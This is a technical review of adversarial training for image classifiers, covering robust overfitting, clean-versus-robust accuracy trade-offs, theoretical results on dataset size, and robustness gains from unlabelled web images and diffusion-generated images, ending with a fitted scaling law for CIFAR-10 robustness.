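A network can have low robust accuracy because it never learned to resist attacks on its training images, or because that resistance does not carry over to new images. The first problem, unlike the second, requires a larger network or better optimisation, and more images would only make the training set harder to fit.

Schmidt and colleagues trained a wide residual network, a large convolutional network with shortcut connections between layers, on CIFAR-10. It fitted the attacked training images almost perfectly but reached only 47% accuracy on attacked test images. Its accuracy on clean test images was about 87%, so most of the shortfall appeared only under attack. On MNIST, robust accuracy was around 90%, with only a small difference between training and test images. Schmidt and colleagues concluded that CIFAR-10 might be too small to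 train a standard convolutional network robustly.

Networks with certified robustness behave the same way, so a weak attack did not produce the apparent fit. Prach and Lampert trained a fully connected 1-Lipschitz network for 3,000 epochs without random cropping or flipping, aiming for larger margins. The network was provably robust on almost every CIFAR-10 training image, even at a Euclidean radius of 1, which is seven times the usual radius. It did much worse on test images at every radius.

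For networks trained against PGD, the problem gets worse during training. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) measured robust accuracy on test images after every epoch. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, they lowered the learning rate, which controls the size of each weight adjustment, at epochs 100 and 150. Robust accuracy reached 56.8% shortly after the first reduction. It then fell to 48.6% by the end of training, even though the loss on attacked training images kept decreasing.

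Rice and colleagues call this robust overfitting. Ordinary image classifiers rarely show it, since their test performance usually keeps improving until the end of training. The robust accuracies below are 100% minus their error rates. The best value is the highest test-set accuracy at any epoch, and the final value is the average over the last five epochs.

| Dataset | Norm and budget | Best | Final |
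|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | Maximum, 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| SVHN | Euclidean, 128/255 | 74.8% | 73.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Maximum, 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Euclidean, 128/255 | 71.6% | 68.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | Maximum, 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | Euclidean, 128/255 | 43.2% | 37.5% |
| ImageNet | Maximum, 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |
| ImageNet | Euclidean, 76/255 | 37.0% | 5.2% |

The table is poor evidence about how dataset size by itself affects overfitting. ImageNet has the most images and the largest drops, but its images are split among 1,000 classes, with about 1,200 per class compared with 5,000 for CIFAR-10. The final value at 4/255 also varied by almost nine points across the last epochs.

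The simplest remedy is early stopping, which means keeping the weights from the epoch with the best robust accuracy on images outside the training set. With early stopping, plain PGD training reached a robust error of 43.2%, matching the 43.4% published for the two-part TRADES loss. When Rice and colleagues reproduced TRADES, its robust error also rose, from 44.1% at its best to 50.6% at the end of training. Much of the apparent progress in training methods since 2017 came from the choice of when to stop.

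With one exception, other common remedies for overfitting did no better than early stopping. Reducing the learning rate more smoothly gave smoother curves but a lower peak in robust accuracy. Penalizing large weights, blanking out parts of images and blending pairs of images all reduced overfitting to some degree. Larger networks were more robust overall but still overfitted. The exception, which sometimes did better than early stopping, also trained on additional unlabeled images.

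Robust overfitting can distort a learning curve. On CIFAR-10, the same network trained on the same images can have a robust accuracy eight percentage points lower at the end of training than at its best epoch. A curve that mixes final and best-epoch results can therefore appear to rise or flatten for reasons unrelated to the number of images. Even with early stopping, a best robust accuracy of 56.8% leaves more than four in ten attacked test images misclassified.

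### What robustness costs in clean accuracy

Robust training usually lowers clean accuracy. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization*, compare two networks on CIFAR-10:

| | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy, training images | 100% | 100% |
| Clean accuracy, test images | 95.2% | 87.3% |
| Robust accuracy, training images | not given | 100% |
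| Robust accuracy, test images | 3.5% | 45.8% |

Adversarial training raised robust accuracy by 42 points and lowered clean accuracy by eight. Raghunathan and colleagues looked for the cause of the loss in the limited number of training examples because they rejected two other explanations. The first is that the two aims conflict, so that even unlimited data would leave a choice between them. That would be true if the attacker could move images across the true boundary between classes, but they argue that perturbations too small to see don't do this, so some classifier should be good at both. The second is that the network can't represent such a classifier, but this one reached 100% accuracy on both clean and attacked training images.

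Their demonstration is a small regression problem in which the learner predicts a number y from a number x. In nearly all examples, x is a whole number and y equals x plus some noise. In a few, x lies slightly to either side of a whole number, and the correct output is the same as at that whole number. The true function is a staircase with a flat step around each whole number. Both kinds of training minimise a convex loss, which has no poor local solutions, so a failure of optimisation cannot explain the results.

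With only 40 examples, the ordinary learner fits a straight line. The line is wrong at the rare points beside the whole numbers but nearly right everywhere else, including at whole numbers missing from the training set. The robust learner must be flat around every training example, so it needs a more complicated function, which does badly at the steps missing from the training set. With 25,000 examples, every whole number appears in the training set, and the robust learner fits the staircase. Its clean error then falls below the ordinary learner's because it is also right at the rare points.

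Raghunathan and colleagues looked for the same trend on subsets of CIFAR-10, using a wide residual network, which is far from linear, and budgets from 1/255 to 4/255. They measured clean accuracy and found that adversarial training reduced it less as the subsets grew. They extrapolate that enough data would eliminate the loss. The evidence that the loss shrinks is strong for these budgets, but it did not disappear at any size they measured, and their largest budget was half the standard 8/255.

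Adversarial training does not always reduce clean accuracy, even with few examples. If the true function in the staircase problem is flat, the robust learner's preference for flat functions is correct from the start, and it has the lower clean error at every dataset size Raghunathan and colleagues tried. They found something similar on MNIST, where adversarial training with perturbations of up to 0.3 of the pixel range lowered a small network's clean error, most of all on the smallest subsets. Earlier work had found the opposite on MNIST, and Raghunathan and colleagues attribute the difference to their weight initialisation, which made the training more successful.

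With the dataset fixed, the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy can be very large. Prach and Lampert trained the same 1-Lipschitz network for either aim by changing a single number, t, in the loss, which divides the class scores by their spread plus t. With t at zero, only the relative sizes of the scores matter, so the scores can all be tiny and the network can still classify well. The network reached 93.2% clean accuracy but 0.0% certified robust accuracy. With t at 0.1, the scores have to be large compared with 0.1 to give a low loss, which favors the wide margins that certificates need. Clean accuracy fell to 76.8%, and certified robust accuracy rose to 61.7%.

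No value of t gave a good result on both measures. The zero is only a lower bound, but the experiment shows that the restrictions on the network do not prevent high clean accuracy, and that the network can generalise well when it does not have to be robust. The number of images stayed the same, so the experiment does not show how the trade-off would change with more images.

### When more data widens the clean gap

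Chen, Min and colleagues (2020), in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, prove that extra training examples can widen the gap in clean performance between robust and ordinary models. One would expect the gap to close if adversarial training needs more data. Their models are linear, and they use no images. The data are mostly two Gaussian clouds like those that Schmidt and colleagues used to compare robust and ordinary learning. The gap is a difference in loss on unmodified inputs, so the result does not concern robust accuracy.

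Suppose that a coordinate has a class mean of μ for one class and −μ for the other, with noise of size σ. If the attacker's budget ε is below μ, the gap first grows with the number of examples, then shrinks towards zero. It grows at least until n reaches

$$2\,\Big(\frac{\sigma}{\mu}\Big)^{2}\ln\frac{1}{1-\varepsilon/\mu}$$

This number increases without bound as ε approaches μ. If ε is above μ, the gap grows with every added example toward a positive limit.

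A single coordinate is enough to see why. Let u be the average of yx over the training examples, which is the learner's estimate of μ. The loss is −ywx, and the weight w must lie between −1 and 1. Ordinary training then maximises wu, which gives a weight of +1 if u is positive and −1 if it is negative. The attacker can always lower the classifier's score by ε|w|, so robust training maximises

$$w\,u-\varepsilon\,|w|$$

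When |u| is larger than ε, the best weight is the same as before. When |u| is smaller than ε, the best weight is zero, because an attack adds more to the loss than any non-zero weight removes. The expected clean losses for μ = 1, σ = 2 and ε = 0.9 are as follows (lower is better).

| Training examples | Ordinary model | Robust model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.38 | −0.35 | 0.03 |
| 25 | −0.99 | −0.60 | 0.39 |
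| 100 | −1.00 | −0.69 | 0.31 |
| 1,600 | −1.00 | −0.98 | 0.02 |

The robust model improves in every row. The gap widens at first because the ordinary model improves faster. The ordinary model requires only enough data to determine whether μ is positive, while the robust model also requires enough to establish that μ exceeds 0.9. Both models can therefore improve steadily while the gap grows. This early widening is also compatible with the CIFAR-10 result of Raghunathan and colleagues, if their subsets were already large enough to be past the peak in the gap.

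A follow-up, *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (Min, Chen and Karbasi, 2020), examines whether more data can make the robust model itself worse on clean inputs. For the same linear model and loss, it describes three cases that depend on the attacker's strength. With a weak attacker, clean loss falls with every added example. With an attacker somewhat weaker than the signal μ, clean loss falls, rises and falls again, a pattern known as double descent. With an attacker at least as strong as the signal, clean loss rises once the dataset is large enough.

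The middle case depends on a formula that does not follow from the training objective. Min and colleagues take from the earlier paper a robust weight of sign(u − ε·sign(u)). When u lies between 0 and ε, this weight is −1, which points against the evidence. With u = 0.5 and ε = 1, the robust objective is −1.5 for a weight of −1, −0.5 for a weight of +1 and 0 for a weight of zero, so zero gives the highest value and is the correct solution. Using zero halves the gap that Chen and colleagues calculate, but their main result still holds because the gap grows and shrinks at the same dataset sizes. The double descent in this linear model disappears, because with this correction clean loss falls steadily whenever ε is below μ.

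The strong-attacker case survives, and it has a simple explanation. If ε is above μ, using the coordinate is a mistake under attack. A learner with few examples may overestimate μ and use the coordinate anyway, which happens to help on clean inputs. With more examples it discovers that the signal is too weak and sets the weight to zero, so clean loss gets worse. Its expected loss under attack is

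$$(\varepsilon-\mu)\,P(u>\varepsilon)+(\varepsilon+\mu)\,P(u<-\varepsilon)$$

When ε is above μ, both terms are positive and both probabilities shrink as n grows, so the robust loss falls with every added example. When ε is below μ, the first term is negative and its probability grows, so the robust loss also falls. In this model, more data never increases the robust loss, which is the quantity that adversarial training minimises.

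Min and colleagues also ran simulations with one-dimensional Gaussian data and μ = σ = 1, counting classification errors instead of using the linear loss. As the training set grew, clean error fell for budgets up to 0.5, apart from the first few examples, and rose for budgets above 1. For budgets between about 0.7 and 1, it rose and then fell. With a support vector machine, which looks for the widest margin between two classes, more data started to make clean error worse at a budget between 0.5 and 0.7, although the signal in each of the two coordinates was 1. Extra data can therefore raise clean error even when the attack budget is smaller than the signal.

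One of their constructions shows how clean error can grow with more data when the attacker is strong. Points of the two classes lie directly opposite each other across a line, each at a distance μ from it, and the classifier is a boundary that can bend up or down at each position. To protect a training point, the classifier must push the boundary away from it by the attacker's full budget. If the budget exceeds 2μ, the boundary passes the point on the opposite side, and the classifier gets that point wrong. More training points produce more of these errors, so clean error grows. But a budget of 2μ is exactly enough to move a point of one class to the position of a point in the other. Researchers choose image budgets to prevent this, so the construction has little bearing on standard tests unless those budgets are too large.

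### When adversarial training raises robust error

Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2022) show in *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy* that, with few training examples, a model trained against an attack can be less robust to that same attack than a model with ordinary training. They prove this for linear classifiers and observe it in neural networks.

The theorem concerns directed attacks, which use their whole perturbation budget to remove information about the class. In the linear model, the first coordinate of an input is exactly r/2 for one class and −r/2 for the other, and the remaining d − 1 coordinates are pure noise. The attacker may change only the first coordinate, by less than r/2, so the true class never changes and a classifier that uses only that coordinate is perfectly robust.

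When there are fewer examples than noise coordinates, the learner can also separate the training examples by their noise alone. It chooses the boundary with the widest margin, which uses both sources. The attack during training moves each example towards the true boundary along the first coordinate and leaves its noise unchanged. Noise therefore looks relatively more useful, and the boundary tilts towards it. With noise of standard deviation 1, the robust error is

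$$\Phi\!\left(-\,\frac{(r/2-\varepsilon_{\text{train}})\,(r/2-\varepsilon_{\text{test}})}{\tilde\gamma}\right)$$

where Φ gives the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below a value, and γ̃ is the margin available from noise alone, roughly √(d/n). A larger training budget always increases this error.

For r = 12, d = 1,000 and n = 50, with a test budget of 4, ordinary training gives a robust error of about 0.4%, while adversarial training with a budget of 4 gives about 19%. The adversarially trained model is less sensitive to changes in the first coordinate only because it uses that coordinate less, and as a result it makes many more errors on clean inputs. With 200 examples in the same problem, the robust error after adversarial training falls to about 4%. When examples are very scarce compared with the number of dimensions, ordinary training also fails and the difference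 between the methods shrinks.

Clarysse and colleagues then attacked CIFAR-10 images with a black square of 2 by 2 pixels, placed wherever it does the most damage. Adversarial training against such squares gave a higher robust error than ordinary training when the training subset was small, but a lower error when it was large. The square covers only 0.4% of the image, but it can wipe out a detail, whereas a budget of 8/255 keeps every pixel close to its original value.

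A shorter version of the paper, also titled *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy*, describes similar results for larger images. Networks had to tell water birds from land birds in images made by pasting cut-out birds onto random backgrounds. The attacker could add motion blur to the bird or change its brightness, but could not alter the background. The networks were pretrained on ImageNet and had nearly perfect clean accuracy, but adversarial training still made them less robust to these changes when they had few bird images to train on.

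These experiments measure robust error and use real networks, so they are stronger counter-evidence than the results on clean loss. They apply more narrowly than the paper's title suggests, because the harm depends on attacks aimed at the object itself and on small training sets. An ordinary maximum-norm attack can put most of its perturbation into directions that have little to do with the true class, and adversarial training helps by teaching the network to ignore them. In the comparison by Raghunathan and colleagues, it raised robust accuracy on the full CIFAR-10 training set from 3.5% to 45.8%. Even with the black squares, adversarial training hurt when there were too few images but helped on larger subsets.

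## Adding unlabelled and generated images

CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, and robust accuracy is still rising when a network has used them all. Researchers first added unlabelled photographs from the web, and later added images from a generative model. Both raised robust accuracy by several percentage points. The gain from generated images is harder to interpret, because the generative model usually learned from the same 50,000 images.

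### Training on images without labels

A robust classifier must give the same answer on an image and on every permitted perturbation of it. A trainer can penalise changes of answer without knowing the correct one. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues, 2019) divides robust error into the error on unmodified images and the further error that the attack causes. For Mądry and colleagues' photograph classifier, the attack causes about 41 of the 54 percentage points of robust error, and unlabelled images can help reduce that part.

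Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, call their method robust self-training. They first train an ordinary, non-robust classifier on the labelled images. This classifier then assigns a label, known as a pseudo-label, to every new image. Finally, they train a second network adversarially on both sets, minimising

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} L_{\text{rob}}(\theta,x_i,y_i)\;+\;w\sum_{j=1}^{m} L_{\text{rob}}(\theta,\tilde x_j,\tilde y_j)$$

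The first sum covers the n labelled images, and the second covers the m new images with their pseudo-labels ỹ. The loss is TRADES, and w sets how much the new images count. The labeller doesn't have to be robust, because it only classifies unmodified images, and on CIFAR-10 it gets 96% of them right. The last step must use adversarial training. When Carmon and colleagues trained an ordinary network on the same enlarged dataset, clean accuracy rose by 0.4 points, but robust accuracy was zero.

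Uesato and colleagues independently developed nearly the same method. One of their variants uses no pseudo-labels and penalises only the change in the network's output under attack.

### Why one label can be enough

Both papers use the two-Gaussian model of Schmidt and colleagues, in which one example is enough for clean accuracy but robust accuracy requires on the order of ε²√d examples. Uesato and colleagues prove that all but one of those examples can be unlabelled.

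To see why, suppose that the labeller is right on a share p of the new examples. The robust learner averages each input multiplied by its pseudo-label, which gives approximately

$$\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}\tilde y_j\tilde x_j\;\approx\;(2p-1)\,\theta+\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt m}\,g,\qquad g\sim\mathcal N(0,I)$$

The wrong labels cancel some of the right ones, so the signal shrinks by a factor of 2p − 1. This does little harm, because a linear classifier gives the same answers if all its weights shrink together. Only the noise relative to the signal matters, and more inputs reduce it. The learner needs about 1/(2p − 1)² times as many examples as it would with perfect labels, which is 1.6 times as many if 90% of the pseudo-labels are right and nine times as many if two thirds are. (The approximation ignores a slight dependence between the labelling errors and the noise, which is negligible in high dimensions.)

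Irrelevant inputs also raise the number of examples needed. Carmon and colleagues consider a mixture in which only a share α of the new inputs contains any signal. The total number of inputs must then grow by a factor of 1/α², so a learner needs four times as many if half are irrelevant.

Labels also matter little in experiments on real images. Carmon and colleagues used SVHN, which has a core training set of 73,000 house-number images and an extra set of 531,000 easier ones. At a budget of 4/255, a network trained on the core set had a robust accuracy of 75.3%. Adding the extra images raised it to 86.0% without their labels and 86.4% with them. All three networks had the same architecture and number of training steps, so the gain of over ten points came from the extra images. The training set had doubled about three times, so the gain was roughly 3.5 points per doubling.

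On CIFAR-10, Uesato and colleagues started with 4,000 labelled images and reached 32.5% robust accuracy against a 20-step attack. Adding 32,000 images raised this to 54.1% when the new images were unlabelled and 55.5% when they were labelled. In another test, they gave half of the added images a random wrong label, and robust accuracy fell by less than ten points.

### Half a million photographs from the web

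To go beyond 50,000 images, both groups used 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of web search results from which CIFAR-10 was hand-picked. Most of its images show none of the ten classes, so Carmon and colleagues trained a classifier with eleven outputs, one for each class and one for "none of these". They removed near-copies of test images and kept the 50,000 images that the classifier assigned most confidently to each class. The resulting 500,000 images include many that are labelled as frogs or deer but show something else.

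With these images, robust accuracy at 8/255 reached 62.5% against a carefully tuned PGD attack, compared with 55.4% for the released TRADES model. Clean accuracy also rose, from 84.9% to 89.7%. The group's own networks showed robust overfitting when trained without the new images, but not when trained with them.

Certified robust accuracy rose too, so weak attacks don't explain the gain. Carmon and colleagues trained the network to give stable answers under random Gaussian noise. At test time, the classifier returns the network's most common answer over many noisy copies of an image. A large enough majority proves, up to a small chance of statistical error, that no perturbation below a certain Euclidean length can change the answer. The new images raised certified accuracy by three to five points across a range of lengths. At a length of 0.435, which also covers every perturbation of up to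 2/255 per colour value, it rose from 58.6% to 63.8%.

Uesato and colleagues got a less encouraging result from the same collection. They ranked images with a classifier that had no "none of these" output, and they tested with MultiTargeted, a stronger attack than ordinary PGD. TRADES scored 52.6% on this test. Using the same architecture, they matched that score with 100,000 new images, reached 53.4% with 200,000 and fell to 49.0% with 500,000. They blame the drop on the larger number of images that belong to none of the classes. With 200,000 images, the gain over TRADES was 5.1 points against the 20-step attack but only 0.8 points against MultiTargeted.

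The network was also too small for the larger dataset, since its robust accuracy was low even on the training images. Increasing its depth from 34 to 106 layers, with the same 200,000 extra images, raised robust accuracy from 53.4% to 56.3%.

Carmon and colleagues trained on subsets of their 500,000 images to see whether the gains would level off. The first 100,000 gave about half of the total gain, and they thought the benefit probably levelled off at around 500,000 for their network and computing budget. This evidence is weak because they used the same training settings at every size, and the run with 40,000 new images did worse than the baseline. They also couldn't easily test larger sets, because the collection contains few further images that clearly belong to the ten classes.

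### Generating images from the original 50,000

The creators of Tiny Images later withdrew it because it contained offensive images. Researchers have since used generative models to make additional images instead. Diffusion models, the most successful kind, learn to remove noise from images, then make a new image by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step.

*Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues, 2021) uses a procedure close to robust self-training. A diffusion model, DDPM, learns from the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and produces a million new ones. An ordinary classifier trained on the same 50,000 labels the generated images. A robust network then trains on batches that mix original and generated images in a fixed proportion.

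The experiments used two wide residual networks that are now standard in this work: WRN-28-10, with 28 layers and 36 million weights, and WRN-70-16, with 70 layers and 267 million. The million generated images raised robust accuracy at 8/255, measured against AutoAttack combined with MultiTargeted, from 54.4% to 60.7% for the smaller network and from 57.1% to 63.6% for the larger one. With 100 million images and five times as much training, the larger network reached 66.1%, slightly above the 65.9% of an earlier network of the same architecture that had trained on real images from the Tiny Images collection.

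Other groups found similar gains. *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models* (Sehwag, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2022) used ten million generated images at a Euclidean budget of 128/255 and reached 77.8%. An earlier network with the same architecture, trained for the same length without generated images, reached 73.7%.

*Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) shows that cutting up or blending the original images does little on its own but helps when combined with weight averaging, in which the final network uses a running average of the weights from the later part of training. This benefit seems to overlap with that of generated images. A later group using a million generated images tried five more elaborate alterations, and none improved on plain cropping and flipping.

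### When generated images help

According to Gowal and colleagues, a network of limited capacity trained only on generated images could be as robust as one trained on the true distribution of photographs if two conditions hold. The labeller must be right on every realistic image, and the generator must produce each kind of image as often as it occurs in reality.

A network with unlimited capacity can learn from a much worse generator. The labeller must still be accurate, and every kind of realistic image must have some chance, however small, of being generated. The generator must also never produce an image that is within the attack budget of a realistic one and that the labeller misclassifies. Under these conditions, the network can learn the rare realistic images without the many unrealistic ones reducing its accuracy on them.

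This theory explains why even unrealistic generated images can help. Gowal and colleagues fitted a Gaussian distribution to the images of each CIFAR-10 class and drew a million samples, which look like blurry patches of colour. Adding them raised robust accuracy by 0.9 points when 80% of each batch came from the original images. The gain is small but larger than the variation of about 0.4 points between repeated runs without generated images.

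The conditions also imply that larger networks should learn better from poor images. To test this, Gowal and colleagues treated images from another generator, BigGAN, as real, and trained networks on 99% blurry samples and 1% BigGAN images. When that 1% covered all ten classes, WRN-70-16 was 17 points more robust on new BigGAN images than a small 18-layer network. With perfectly realistic training images, the difference was much smaller.

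In practice, the labeller doesn't have to be very accurate. When a classifier that was right only 74% of the time provided the pseudo-labels, adding DDPM images still raised WRN-28-10's robust accuracy to 58.2%, nearly four points higher than training without generated images.

The best mix of original and generated images depends on the generator. Raising the share of generated images makes the batch more varied but less realistic. With DDPM, training on a million generated images alone gave 58.4%, better than training on the 50,000 originals alone, but a mix of the two did better than either. With a more accurate generator, the best share of originals was about 30% for a million generated images and 20% for five million.

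### From one million to 50 million images

*Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) used the more accurate generator, a diffusion model called EDM. EDM has a lower FID than DDPM, meaning that the statistics of its images are closer to those of real photographs. A WRN-28-10 trained for 800 epochs with a million EDM images reached 64.0% robust accuracy, compared with the 60.7% that Rebuffi and colleagues got using DDPM images and almost the same training procedure.

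Wang and colleagues also varied the quality of EDM images by changing the number of noise-removal steps. Increasing the steps from 5 to 20 lowered the FID from 35.5 to 1.8 and raised robust accuracy from 57.8% to 63.4%. Bartoldson and colleagues later included FID in a fitted scaling law and trained on up to 300 million generated images.

Wang and colleagues then varied only the number of generated images, training WRN-28-10 for 400 epochs each time. In every run, an epoch consisted of 50,000 training images, 35,000 of them generated, so each run used generated images 14 million times. The average number of uses per generated image is 14 million divided by the size of the generated set.

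| Generated images | Average uses of each | Robust accuracy, best epoch | Robust accuracy, last epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 54.4% | 45.3% |
| 50,000 | 280 | 55.7% | 48.9% |
| 100,000 | 140 | 58.9% | 53.4% |
| 200,000 | 70 | 59.9% | 59.1% |
| 500,000 | 28 | 62.8% | 62.8% |
| 1 million | 14 | 63.4% | 63.5% |
| 5 million | 2.8 | 64.1% | 64.1% |
| 10 million | 1.4 | 64.2% | 64.3% |
| 20 million | 0.7 | 64.3% | 64.2% |
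| 50 million | 0.3 | 64.5% | 64.5% |

Robust overfitting is severe without generated images and disappears with about 500,000 of them. The images also have benefits beyond preventing overfitting. Early stopping already avoids most of the damage from overfitting, yet accuracy at the best epoch still rises by nine points when a million generated images are added.

After a million images, the curve looks almost flat, with a gain of 1.2 points over more than five further doublings. Wang and colleagues suggest that the network is too small to benefit from more images. The length of training is another limit. With 20 or 50 million images available, the network trained on no more than 14 million, so the last two rows compare almost identical experiments.

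Longer training confirms that 400 epochs was too short. With 20 million images and a larger batch, robust accuracy rose from 63.7% after 400 epochs to 67.3% after 2,400. Without generated images, increasing training from 400 to 800 epochs lowered the best accuracy from 54.6% to 53.1%. Longer training therefore helps only if there are enough different images.

The next table groups results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 by network. The epoch count for Carmon and colleagues is converted into units of 50,000 images, and they used tuned PGD, a weaker attack than AutoAttack. All the other results use AutoAttack, sometimes combined with MultiTargeted. Batch sizes also differ between runs.

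| Network | Extra images | Epochs | Robust accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 | None | 400 | 54.4% | Gowal and colleagues |
| WRN-28-10 | 500,000 from Tiny Images | 200 | 62.5% (PGD) | Carmon and colleagues |
| WRN-28-10 | 1 million, DDPM | 400 | 60.7% | Gowal and colleagues |
| WRN-28-10 | 1 million, DDPM | 800 | 60.7% | Rebuffi and colleagues |
| WRN-28-10 | 100 million, DDPM | 2,000 | 63.4% | Gowal and colleagues |
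| WRN-28-10 | 1 million, EDM | 400 | 63.4% | Wang and colleagues |
| WRN-28-10 | 5 million, EDM | 1,600 | 66.3% | Wang and colleagues |
| WRN-28-10 | 20 million, EDM | 1,600 | 67.1% | Wang and colleagues |
| WRN-28-10 | 50 million, EDM | 1,600 | 67.2% | Wang and colleagues |
| WRN-70-16 | None | 200 | 57.1% | Gowal and colleagues |
| WRN-70-16 | 1 million, DDPM | 400 | 63.6% | Gowal and colleagues |
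| WRN-70-16 | 100 million, DDPM | 2,000 | 66.1% | Gowal and colleagues |
| WRN-70-16 | 1 million, EDM | 400 | 65.5% | Wang and colleagues |
| WRN-70-16 | 5 million, EDM | 800 | 67.9% | Wang and colleagues |
| WRN-70-16 | 50 million, EDM | 2,000 | 70.7% | Wang and colleagues |

The three EDM runs of 1,600 epochs are the cleanest test of dataset size at these scales. Going from 5 million to 20 million images added 0.8 points, and going on to 50 million added almost nothing, so the gains levelled off for this network, generator and length of training.

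The larger network was still improving, although its runs differed in training length as well as in data. It beat the smaller one by 2.2 points with a million EDM images and by 3.5 points with 50 million. On either network, the first million EDM images added eight or nine points, and the other 49 million, together with longer training, added another four or five. All of the changes therefore contributed to the record of 70.69%.

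Wang and colleagues found the same pattern on CIFAR-100. The robust accuracy of WRN-70-16 had been 30.0% without extra images. It rose to 38.7% with a million EDM images, and to 42.67% with 50 million and longer training.

### Do generated images count as samples?

These generators get all their information about the photographs in CIFAR-10 from the 50,000 training images. The generator, the labeller and the robust network together form one learning algorithm with 50,000 real examples, however many images it generates. A lower bound that holds for every learning algorithm, such as the one proved by Schmidt and colleagues, therefore also holds for this one.

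In their Gaussian model, generated examples would not help. A generator would have to estimate the class centre θ from the n real examples, and its best estimate would be essentially the average that the robust classifier already uses as its weights. Averaging a million generated examples would only recover this estimate, with a little extra noise. New unlabelled inputs from the true distribution do help, because each contains new information about θ.

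The gain on CIFAR-10 must therefore come from better use of the same photographs. Adversarial training on the 50,000 originals gives about 54% or 57% robust accuracy, depending on the network, while the best procedure with generated images gives over 70%. The curves from the CIFAR-10 subset experiments may also lie far below what the images allow, because they show only what one training method achieves at each dataset size.

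The generator probably contributes assumptions about how images vary. Its architecture and training shape how it fills the gaps between the training photographs, and researchers refined both over years of work on image generation. The robust network learns these assumptions by training on the generated images.

Generated images can help only if the generator does more than copy its training images. To check this, Gowal and colleagues used the features of a separate network to find each generated image's nearest neighbour among 10,000 training images, 10,000 test images and the other generated images. For DDPM, the nearest neighbour was a training image in 29.3% of cases and a test image in 29.2%, so its images are evidently no closer to the training images than to the test images. For images made by blending pairs of training images, the shares were 90% and 4%.

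The test could miss a small amount of copying because it includes only a fifth of the training set. If 5% of the generated images were near-copies, the share of training neighbours would exceed the share of test neighbours by about one percentage point, which is close to the sampling error.

Each generated image is a fresh sample from the generator's own distribution, so the curve of robust accuracy against the number of generated images is a real learning curve for that distribution. The results of Wang and colleagues show that adversarial training needs hundreds of thousands of different images before it stops overfitting, even when they all come from one fixed source. This supports the view that adversarial training needs a great deal of data, though it doesn't show how many real photographs would have the same effect.

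How well such a curve describes real photographs depends on the generator. Gowal and colleagues trained WRN-28-10 on a million generated images alone, then tested it on new images from the same generator and on the CIFAR-10 test set. With DDPM, robust accuracy was about 64% on new generated images and 58% on real ones. With BigGAN, it was about 95% and 43%. The BigGAN images were easy to classify robustly, possibly because they varied so little, and more of them could not have closed the gap of over 50 points between generated and real images. A curve for generated images can therefore flatten because of the generator's limits, even if new photographs would still help.

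An experiment by Wang and colleagues on TinyImageNet, which has 100,000 training images in 200 classes, suggests that generated images help more when the generator is trained on more real images. Without generated images, WRN-28-10 had a robust accuracy of 21.6%. Adding a million images from an EDM trained only on TinyImageNet raised it to 23.4%. Adding a million images of the same 200 classes from an EDM trained on all of ImageNet, which has over ten times as many photographs, raised it to 31.3%. The two runs with generated images used the same network and number of epochs. They differed in the share of original images in each batch, and the generators may differ in other ways too, but the additional real photographs are the most obvious explanation for the eight-point gap.

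## The scaling law fitted to adversarial training

Most record-setting runs on CIFAR-10 changed the number of generated images, their quality and the size of the network at the same time, so they don't show how much each change contributed. Bartoldson and colleagues varied them separately and fitted a formula to the results. It predicts that robust accuracy keeps rising slowly towards a limit near 90%. The formula works well at sizes close to those they trained, but the limit is much less certain because it depends on the curve's shape far beyond any measurement.

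### More than 230 training runs

The experiment used eight WideResNets with 6 million to 316 million weights. Their training images came from seven generator settings. Five used the diffusion model EDM with 5, 6, 7, 10 or 20 noise-removal steps, and the other two used the newer generators PFGM++ and DG. The FID ranged from 35.54 for EDM with five steps down to 1.65 for DG.

Bartoldson and colleagues trained every network on 5, 10, 30, 70 and 100 million images in four of the settings, and on 5, 10 and 30 million in the other three. This gave 232 combinations of network and dataset. One more run, on 300 million images from the three best generators, brought the total to 233.

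The networks trained on almost every image only once, and never on the original photographs. A network with ten times as many images therefore trained for ten times as long, so the law can't separate the value of new images from that of longer training.

Before the main runs, a search over batch sizes and learning rates gave suitable values for each range of dataset sizes.

The scaling law uses the TRADES loss, which combines clean and robust performance, measured on attacked CIFAR-10 test images. Robust accuracy in the fits is accuracy against a 40-step PGD attack, which tends to be about one percentage point higher than accuracy against AutoAttack.

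### The formula and its constants

For a network with N weights, D training images and a generator whose FID is F, the law is

$$L=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B'}{D^{\beta}}+E',\qquad B'=B\,(1+F)^{\zeta},\qquad E'=E\,(1+F)^{\varepsilon}$$

The fitted multipliers are 6.69 for A, 9.89 for B and 0.48 for E. The fitted exponents are 0.24 for α, 0.23 for β, 0.16 for ε and −0.28 for ζ.

The ε is an exponent, not the perturbation budget. The term with N is the loss due to the network's limited size, and it shrinks by about 15% when the number of weights doubles. The term with D is the loss due to the limited number of images, and it also shrinks by about 15% when that number doubles. E′ is the irreducible loss, which would remain even with unlimited data and an unlimited network.

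Hoffmann and colleagues used the same three terms in a 2022 scaling law for language models, but the dependence on image quality is new. Because ε is positive, lower-quality images raise the irreducible loss. Because ζ is negative, they also make B′ smaller, so adding more of them reduces the loss by less.

A straight line converts the loss into robust accuracy:

$$\text{accuracy}\approx 1.2575-0.7496\,L$$

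Bartoldson and colleagues fitted this line to the networks trained on DG images, where it explains 98% of the variation in accuracy.

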